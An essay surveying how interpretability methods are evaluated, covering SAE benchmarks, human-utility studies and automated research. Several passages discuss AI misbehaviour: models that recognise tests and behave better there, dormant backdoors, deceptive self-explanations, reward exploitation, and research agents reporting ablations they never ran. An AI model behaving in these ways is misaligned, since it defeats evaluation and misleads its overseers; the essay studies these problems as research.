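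Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out a limit of scoring descriptions by a single rebuilt activation. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, and another fits a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In both cases the best single guess is 0 and its average squared error is 1, so the score can't distinguish the two descriptions. Their alternative rewards the verbalizer for describing the whole range of activations that fit. They report that this slows but doesn't stop the growth of false claims during training, and that it keeps the benefits of the original method.

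Training a natural language autoencoder for longer doesn't always make its explanations more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the explanations help with auditing tasks, such as noticing that a misleading hint had influenced a model. Performance on every task improved early in training, but extended training could worsen performance on some of them. A researcher who used the training objective to decide when to stop could miss this decline.

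These tests also miss important ways in which human readers differ from language models. A language model can read 32,768 descriptions for every token without getting tired, and it may recognise concepts that a person would have to look up. A reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer could learn to rely on quirks of its wording that mean nothing to a person. The tests also mostly measure whether the reader can predict or rebuild activations, not whether it can predict what the whole model will do or work out how to fix it.

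### Do explanations help people?

The direct way to find out is to compare people who have an explanation with people who don't. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, define explanation utility as:

explanation utility = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose 40 people predict whether a model will answer or refuse new requests. Half of them see an explanation of the model and are right 75% of the time, and the other half are right 60% of the time. The explanation's utility is the difference, 15 percentage points, and it would be negative if the explanation misled people.

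Utility depends on the readers and the test cases as well as the explanation. Readers who know the max-of-K model's task already predict its output correctly on about 99.9% of random inputs, so no explanation could have a utility above about 0.1 percentage points. If the test used only inputs that the model gets wrong, the same readers would score zero, and a good explanation could add up to 100 points. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses the same difference in accuracy to reanalyse studies of people working with AI, and finds that the room for an explanation to improve people's performance varies widely between tasks. It recommends first testing people without explanations to see what they are missing. One of its cases also includes heatmaps that highlight words at random. Comparing real explanations with random ones helps to separate the effect of an explanation's content from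 the effect of showing people any explanation.

Barez and colleagues similarly define debugging utility as the chance that someone fixes an error with the explanation minus the chance without it. They also suggest checking whether different people interpret an explanation the same way, since one that everyone reads differently is hard to rely on.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang et al., 2026) reports a controlled study of whether more accurate explanations help people predict an AI's decisions. The 200 participants predicted whether an AI would label each of a series of wavy curves A or B. A curves had an added peak and B curves had an added valley, but random peaks and valleys elsewhere made these hard to spot. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that supposedly determined the decision. For one group it covered exactly the right part, and for the others it was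 shifted to overlap the right part by 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Overlap with the right part | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

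Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% overlap than at 100%, but reducing overlap further to 55% made no meaningful difference. The result for 85% was inconclusive. Raising an explanation's correctness score from 55% to 70% might therefore not help readers, at least on a task like this one.

The averages also hide large differences between people. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the decisions, while many others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could name the rule, while nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have understood the rule without being able to put it into words, but the result is a reason to test prediction and explanation separately. Asking people whether they understand is even less reliable. In the group with 55% overlap, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their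 predictions were barely better than guessing.

Every participant saw a heatmap, so the study can neither measure explanation utility nor show whether the worst heatmaps misled people or just failed to help. Baer and colleagues also simulated the AI, which let them control exactly how correct each explanation was but made the task much simpler than predicting a real network.

Earlier studies give mixed results on whether more correct explanations help people. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. Colin and colleagues compared several kinds of heatmap and found no clear link between correctness scores and how well people predicted an image classifier's output. On some datasets, people predicted worse with heatmaps that scored higher on correctness. The heatmaps also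 differed in appearance and complexity, so correctness may not have caused the worse predictions.

There is less evidence on whether explanations help people change models. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) studied concept bottleneck models, which detect named concepts in an input and base their answer on them. Users can override a concept and see how the answer changes. Experts split their changes almost evenly between correcting errors and adjusting concepts to see what would happen, and they made fewer changes over time. The paper interprets this decline as a sign that they had learned how the model behaved. That's plausible, but they may instead have lost interest. Counting changes doesn't show whether people became better at repairing the model, which is what debugging utility would measure.

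These studies used heatmaps and named concepts instead of circuits or SAE latents, so they are only indirect evidence about mechanistic interpretability. Better evidence would require many participants. Baer and colleagues calculated that they needed about 50 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points. Comparing ten methods with groups of that size would take about 500 people for a single task. Barez and colleagues add that expertise can distort the results, because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may mean little to a doctor, and vice versa.

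### Does explaining the loss count as understanding?

Because studies with people are expensive, researchers often report the percentage of loss explained, which applies the loss recovered metric to an explanation. They disagree about how much a high percentage shows.

Critics say an explanation can account for 100% of the loss and still miss the most important fact about a system. Suppose an AI system acts as a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to seize power. If the test data never includes such a chance, the explanation "it behaves as a helpful assistant" scores 100%. The score can be nearly perfect even if the test data includes the dangerous case. If the explanation fails on one token in a million and adds 10 to the loss there, the average loss rises by 0.00001. If the gap in loss between the ablated and intact models is 7.0, the explanation still recovers more than 99.999%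 of it.

Defenders of the measure reply that explaining a high share of a language model's loss *in terms a person can follow* would be a major achievement. "It behaves as a helpful assistant" doesn't specify the next word, and nobody can write rules that predict text nearly as well as a language model. Paulo and Belrose's difficulty with a single layer of a small model supports this. But the argument doesn't apply to tasks with a known solution. "It outputs the largest number" explains almost all of the max-of-K model's loss, and anyone could have written it without looking inside the model. For such tasks, the explanation also needs a test of its inner steps, such as causal scrubbing.

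The two sides mostly agree once they separate measuring progress from guaranteeing safety. The percentage can be a good measure of how much researchers have learned but still provide little evidence about whether a system is safe. Researchers could avoid this problem by running the explanation instead of the model, so that nothing unexplained could affect what the system does, but current explanations perform too badly for that.

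People still disagree about whether a dangerous mechanism would affect ordinary inputs. A system that constantly considered whether to deceive its users would do related computation on many inputs, so a good explanation of 99.9% of the loss would probably have to include that computation. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone trained into a model to appear only after a rare trigger, might do nothing until then. Explaining a high percentage of the loss is therefore better evidence against mechanisms that are always running than against dormant ones.

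### Can anyone hold a large model in mind?

Even if each part of a model had a perfect description, nobody could read them all. Gao and colleagues' SAE for one layer of GPT-4 has 16 million latents. Reading their descriptions at one minute each would take more than 130 years of full-time work, and the descriptions would not cover how the latents interact.

The Principle of Explanatory Optimism, named by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms neural networks learn. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable unless the conjecture is true. Even if it is true of every algorithm in a model, the model may contain too many algorithms for one person to know.

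A person could answer one question about a model at a time without knowing everything about it, but they would have to identify the parts relevant to that question. To be certain that a model chooses names in a particular way, they have to rule out any structure elsewhere that would change the answer, such as the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

If a person had to read the whole model to rule out hidden structure, answering one question about it would be as hard as understanding all of it. But in the max-of-K proofs, a computer accounted for hidden structure by assuming the worst about whatever the explanation left out. The objection is therefore too strong as a claim about what is possible in principle, though it describes language models today, for which short proofs of this kind aren't yet available.

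A less demanding goal is to give answers more reliable than those from testing behaviour alone, without claiming certainty. Backup heads make even this difficult. People can still judge success by explanation utility, which doesn't require anyone to hold the whole model in mind.

Layered summaries could make it easier to find the relevant parts. If each summary covered ten items from the level below, eight levels would cover 16 million latents, and a reader could reach any latent from the top by reading about 80 short descriptions. But every level leaves something out. If a detail had a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it would have only a 66% chance of reaching the top. Rare exceptions would be most likely to disappear, as they did in the descriptions that Schwettmann and colleagues tested. AI Frontiers argues that these edge cases are often where the risks lie, and quotes the psychologist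 Bob Rehder's warning that looking for an explanation can make people overlook exceptions.

AI Frontiers also argues that if a paragraph could capture a model's behaviour, the model itself could probably be far smaller. This is a good argument against expecting a short explanation to reproduce everything the model does. It is a weaker argument against a summary that only directs the reader to the right detail, because such a summary doesn't need to contain that detail.

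*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model should teach people about itself in conversation. The model would keep track of what each person knows and where they are confused, so that it could choose the few details that person needs. Kim and colleagues accept that this approach may miss important behaviours and is less suitable for high-stakes cases where the model might be deceptive. A deceptive model could tailor a clear but false account of itself to each person.

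One proposal for making it harder for a model to lie is to question it while researchers alter its internal parts. A lying model would have to keep its story consistent with the effects of each change. This method has not yet been demonstrated, and it relies on the researchers being able to interpret those effects independently.

A method that relies on conversation is also difficult to score, because the person's questions shape the explanation they receive. Kim and colleagues think language models can stand in for people to some extent, but they regard results on a real task, such as whether people debug a model faster, as essential. In a fair test, evaluators would choose the tasks without consulting the teaching model. Otherwise, the model could prepare people for likely test questions and leave them no better at predicting anything else.

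## How far can measurable scores guide research?

Researchers usually compare interpretability methods using automatically computed scores rather than studies with human readers, but they disagree about what to score. Some want stricter measures of how completely an explanation accounts for a network, while others want to test whether a method helps with a task that matters in itself.

### The case for imperfect scores

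*Ambitious* mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to understand fully how a network works. Its supporters say that knowing the mechanism can settle questions that behaviour leaves open, such as whether a model is only pretending to cooperate. They compare this to using a debugger, which shows each step of a program, instead of guessing from the messages it prints. They also think that people who know why a safety method works can better predict whether it will work on future models.

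Supporters concede that nobody has a precise definition of full understanding, but they don't think the lack of one is holding the field back. By their account, every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has thought of. Researchers can use a weaker test until methods do well on it, then move to a stricter one, and replace any test that turns out to be flawed. Research on AI capabilities has advanced quickly in much this way, without a precise definition of general intelligence.

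The claim about zero scores is roughly right for language models, as Paulo and Belrose showed when they tried to replace one layer of Pythia with written descriptions. It is too pessimistic for small networks, since Redwood Research's hypotheses about the parenthesis checker scored 72–88% under causal scrubbing. Scores in both cases could still improve a lot.

However, a test that gives every method zero can't show which method is better. Researchers have to use weaker tests for that, so the argument depends on whether the weaker tests rank methods correctly. Researchers also have a reason to avoid stricter tests, because anyone who adopts one will report less impressive numbers than their competitors. Supporters acknowledge this and want the field to give more credit for rigour.

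*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an older dialogue between researchers, suggests a test that might be strict without always giving a score of zero. A researcher picks a task that a large model does far better than a small one, then adds an explanation of the large model to the small model. If this closes 80% of the performance gap, the explanation has probably captured something the small model lacked. Loss recovered can't show this, because a small model already recovers most of a large model's loss.

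### Judging a method by what it achieves

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from full reverse-engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team recommends starting from a long-term goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. Researchers then choose a "proxy task" that they can measure on a current model and that should track progress towards the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, and develop new ones only if those fail. The team thinks ambitious research should face the same standard.

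The team reached this view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year, when the team mainly worked on improving reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable but seemed unrealistic, and the team didn't know what a smaller error implied about what an SAE could do.

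The team learned more from testing predictions that could fail. It expected a classifier based on a few readable latents to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but it mostly did not. SAEs also did poorly at removing chosen knowledge from a model. They were better at revealing things nobody had been looking for, such as an internal signal for whether the model knows facts about a person or place. The team concluded that SAEs were useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into them.

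In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), Orgad, Barez and colleagues proposed a similar standard for the whole field. They call research actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for purposes beyond interpretability itself. They assess how precisely a paper specifies an action and how well it tests that action. For example, a procedure that removes a bias from a model, with evidence that it leaves other abilities intact, does well on both criteria, whereas a statement like "This could inform safety research" does badly on both.

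Orgad and colleagues also criticise researchers for comparing interpretability methods only with each other. Someone who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests needs to know whether an SAE works better than a carefully written prompt. But Orgad and colleagues accept that some research should be exploratory, because nobody can predict which findings will become useful. They report that work on induction heads later influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. That work might have scored nothing on a test of immediate usefulness.

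Google DeepMind lets its researchers follow their curiosity for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, before they look for a task that would confirm their findings. The dispute is therefore mostly about how long research should continue without such confirmation, and whether measures like reconstruction error can guide it until then.

### Does better reconstruction predict anything else?

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. One measure was whether a few latents could identify a known concept. Another was whether changing latents could alter one fact about a place without altering others, for example by making the model treat Paris as a city in Japan where people still speak French.

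Reconstruction didn't reliably predict the other results. When fewer than 100 latents were active, a variant of TopK reconstructed best and a design called Matryoshka came fifth of the seven, yet Matryoshka did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity levels. The standard ReLU design reconstructed worst and also lost to other designs on most measures, so reconstruction could help a researcher reject the worst design, but not choose the best.

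One reason is feature absorption, a side effect of training for sparsity. Suppose a model represents "mammal" and "pig" separately, and both are active in a passage about pigs. An SAE with a latent for each would normally activate both. It can instead activate only the "pig" latent, if that latent's direction is the sum of the two original directions. The reconstruction is just as good with fewer active latents, so the training objective favours this change. But the "mammal" latent now activates only for mammals other than pigs, so anyone who uses it to find mammals will miss the pigs.

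Absorption shows how optimising a proxy can make it stop tracking its target. Using fewer latents helps as long as the SAE is removing unnecessary ones. If training still rewards sparsity after that, the SAE can use fewer only by merging or splitting concepts in ways that make the latents misleading. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, reconstruction and automatic description scores generally improved, but they didn't show that absorption had got worse. It worsened only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

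A year later, Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the benchmark, which he had helped to write. He concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures:

- *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is a man. The score is how much of the bias disappears when the researcher switches off latents associated with gender.
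- *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several categories, such as professions. The score is higher if switching off one category's latents harms only that category's classifier.

When the tests switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if more training made the SAEs worse. Chanin also built a perfect SAE for artificial activations with known features, and its latents matched 4,096 of those features exactly. At SCR's standard setting, it scored lower than 11 of 35 ordinary trained SAEs.

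Two of Matryoshka's five wins are on these two measures. The other three are on absorption (which the audit didn't cover), identifying known concepts, and changing single facts. There is still evidence that reconstruction is a poor guide to other qualities, but less than there seemed to be in 2025.

The audit also found that reconstruction error was the most consistent measure. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each from three random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures could reliably tell the variants apart, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine others, a different variant scored best from each starting point. Researchers can measure reconstruction precisely but don't know how much it matters, and most of their measures of more useful qualities are too noisy to compare similar SAEs.

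More data can make a score less noisy. The most reliable alternative to measuring reconstruction is to test whether latents identify known concepts on 113 datasets, while an older version of the test uses five. But even a reliable score can approach its maximum while SAEs are still far from perfect. On the artificial data, almost every trained SAE could identify single features with over 99% accuracy in a standard version of this test, even though their dictionaries' match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect.

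### SAEs against simple baselines

Comparing SAEs with each other doesn't show whether any of them is worth using. For example, someone who wants to detect whether a text is in French could train a probe on one SAE latent, on one raw activation, or on all the activations at once. Karvonen and colleagues found that probes on SAE latents clearly beat probes on the same number of raw activations. But few people who only want an accurate detector would limit themselves to one activation.

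Chanin reports that SAE probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression when Kantamneni and colleagues used it as the baseline. This held when training examples were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data, all situations in which we might expect a readable classifier to help. The two findings are compatible. Latents are a good choice if we have to describe a concept with a few numbers, but that restriction reduces accuracy.

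*AxBench* (2025) compares methods for steering a model's answers towards a chosen concept. SAE users do this by changing a latent's value. Two simpler methods are to ask for the concept in the prompt, or to add the difference between the model's average activations on texts with and without the concept. According to Chanin's summary of the results, both beat SAEs.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They report that when a supervised procedure selects and labels the latents, SAEs perform nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. This suggests that the original comparison tested the labels as much as the SAEs. An SAE could contain an excellent direction for a concept and still fail because the latent was mislabeled or someone picked a different one.

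The rebuttal makes SAEs look more capable, but the practical objection remains. Supervision requires information about the desired concept, and someone who has examples of it can often use a simpler method. Similarly, in Nanda's experience, SAEs do worse than simple methods when researchers know which concept they want, but are good at suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what to look for.

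Benchmarks with a fixed list of concepts test only how well SAEs find known concepts, which is the use at which they are weakest. Discovering unknown concepts is harder to score because there is no list to check the results against. One solution is for one team to train a hidden goal into a model and for another team, which doesn't know the goal, to look for it. Google DeepMind gives this as an example of a proxy task that directly concerns understanding.

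### Success without a correct explanation

A method may succeed at an important task without providing a correct explanation. Google DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this method, which used a single pair of prompts.

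The experiment gave Anthropic a reason to distrust the 0%, but it is weaker evidence about the mechanism. Subtracting the difference may have stopped the model from recognising tests or made it less careful in general, and either would increase misaligned behaviour. Google DeepMind calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. Subtracting random vectors of the same size would help distinguish these explanations, as would checking whether the model also becomes careless on tasks where recognising a test makes no difference.

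Failure at a task doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. Someone who understood exactly how a model represents politeness might still do no better at making it polite than someone who simply asked it to be. If prompting works better than a steering method, that is a good reason not to use the method, but it is weak evidence about whether the researcher has found the mechanism.

When researchers optimise for a proxy task, better scores can also stop reflecting progress on the target task. Google DeepMind imagines a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly writes that it should lie. The detector would score perfectly on a benchmark of models that state their intent to lie, but would miss a model that deceives people without stating it. Further training on the benchmark would make the detector better at recognising these statements, but might not help it detect deception without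 them.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of this approach, argues that researchers can't pursue both understanding and a task score, because the score crowds out the understanding. The Sonnet audit shows how this could happen, since the winning method required very little understanding, which Google DeepMind considers an advantage. The disagreement depends partly on whether such shortcuts will keep working as models become more capable, which current tasks can't show.

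Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, takes a position between the two. If his reputation depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial tests of its behaviour in the near term, but also invest in interpretability in case those tests stopped being enough. Writing in August 2025, he could not point to a clear case in which interpretability had made AI safer. People had noticed GPT-4o's extreme flattery from its behaviour, and OpenAI had fixed it by changing its training and instructions. The Sonnet audit, which came later, is better evidence that internal methods are useful, though it is not evidence for detailed reverse-engineering.

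### What AI agents change

If a computer can calculate a score, AI agents can try thousands of methods and keep those that score best. This makes good scores more valuable, but it also makes flaws in a score, even random noise, more harmful.

Chanin scored one SAE five times on each measure, changing only the random seed. If an agent tests 1,000 SAEs that are exactly as good as this one, and the noise follows a bell curve, the highest score will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The last column of the table uses these assumptions.

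| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Typical best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying concepts on 113 datasets, using five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.806 |
| SCR, switching off 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.200 |
| TPP, switching off 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.162 |

On TPP, the agent would appear to have improved the score by more than 70% even though it had improved nothing. Retesting the winner with new seeds would reveal this, but not a repeatable flaw such as absorption, which improves the sparsity score every time.

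One 2025 proposal for automating interpretability research tries to design a reward that is harder to exploit. It would reward a method for making other tasks faster, in three steps:

1. A research agent develops a method that analyses a model and stores the result, without seeing the tasks that will follow.
2. A second agent attempts those tasks twice, once with the stored analysis and once without it.
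3. The research agent gets a higher reward if the analysis improved the second agent's answers or reduced the computation it needed.

A suitable task is slow to do by observing behaviour but easy to check. One example is predicting which new training examples would improve a model most. Without insight into the model, the second agent might have to train on each of 1,000 candidates separately. If the stored analysis narrowed these to 20, the agent would avoid 98% of that training. Researchers could train on every candidate separately, just once, to check whether the 20 included the best ones.

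This reward doesn't require anyone to define a feature or decide what makes an explanation simple. The method has to help with many tasks it wasn't built for, so a trick that helps with only one earns little reward. About 25 tasks might be enough, according to the proposal.

But the reward doesn't count computation in the first step, so an agent could use that step to build an enormous table of the model's responses. The table might speed up later tasks without explaining anything. According to the proposal, penalizing the length of the stored analysis might prevent some results of this kind. This penalty is another use of description length, so it would also depend on the choice of code.

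A method could also earn the reward without gaming it and still be unreadable. The proposal's author gives only a 5% chance to a complete translation of the model into recognisable parts, 25% to a collection of specialised tools that offer no systematic insight, and 15% to methods that don't use the model's internals at all. These are personal guesses, but they show that the reward measures usefulness to an agent, which may not be the same as a person's understanding.

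The reward also excludes some of the tasks that matter most for safety. An agent searching for situations in which a model behaves badly needs a judge of what counts as bad. If the judge is another AI model, the agent may learn to exploit its biases. The author therefore allows only tasks whose answers can be checked more robustly, and hopes that methods developed on them will transfer to the excluded tasks. Transfer seems more likely for detecting deliberate underperformance than for detecting a plan that unfolds over far longer than any training task.

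Recent studies of automated research in other areas fit this concern. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) reported that automated researchers improved outcomes that had a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and neither study tested interpretability scores.

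Tan's talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* gives more direct evidence, from agents that carry out interpretability experiments. Such experiments suit agents well because they run entirely on computers and many of the claims can be tested by intervention. But some agents reported ablations that were not in their code. In an experiment similar to the one on choosing the right name, an agent's "validation" only checked whether a component was on the agent's own list, without running the model.

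Tan and his colleagues are developing another agent to catch these failures. It checks whether the code follows the research plan, whether a different agent can reproduce the result, and whether the finding helps predict what happens in new settings. Tan acknowledges that they don't yet know how to evaluate the checking agent. Even human reviewers disagree about whether a finding should hold for other models, other tasks or only similar contexts.

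### Making a score more informative

**Held-out tests** use data that played no part in developing the explanation. For automated research, that data has to include whole tasks as well as new examples of old ones. If an agent picks the best of 1,000 methods by their results on held-out tasks, those tasks are no longer held out, and the winning method needs another test on unused tasks. Lan and colleagues also recommend repeating activation patching with several kinds of altered prompt, since the choice of prompt can change the result.

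Adversarial tests look for cases in which the explanation fails. In the absorption example, every passage that activates the "mammal" latent is about a mammal, so checking those passages would reveal nothing wrong. The tester has to start with passages about mammals and look for ones where the latent stays off. Suppose it stays off only for passages about pigs, which make up 5% of the mammal passages. A random sample of mammal passages would then give a score of about 95%, while a tester who suspects absorption and tries only pigs would get 0%. Both scores are correct, but the second matters more to someone who needs to catch every case.

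Researchers can interpret an SAE's score by comparing it with the scores of random SAEs at the low end and Chanin's perfect SAE at the high end. A measure is suspect if it can't separate trained SAEs from random ones, or if it scores the perfect SAE below trained ones. Perfect SAEs are available only for artificial data, so a measure that passes both tests may still fail on a language model.

An auditor who runs a paper's code can find problems that the paper and its scores don't reveal, such as an ablation missing from the code. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can add replications, failed experiments and criticisms after publication, and trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. They expect useful practices from the platform to develop into reporting standards, like those biologists adopted for experiments that measure the activity of many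 genes at once. They don't want a completed checklist to certify a study as correct, because a study can follow every rule and still be wrong.

An audit can also change how people read published results. Anyone who chose an SAE because of its SCR or TPP score now has a reason to recheck that choice.
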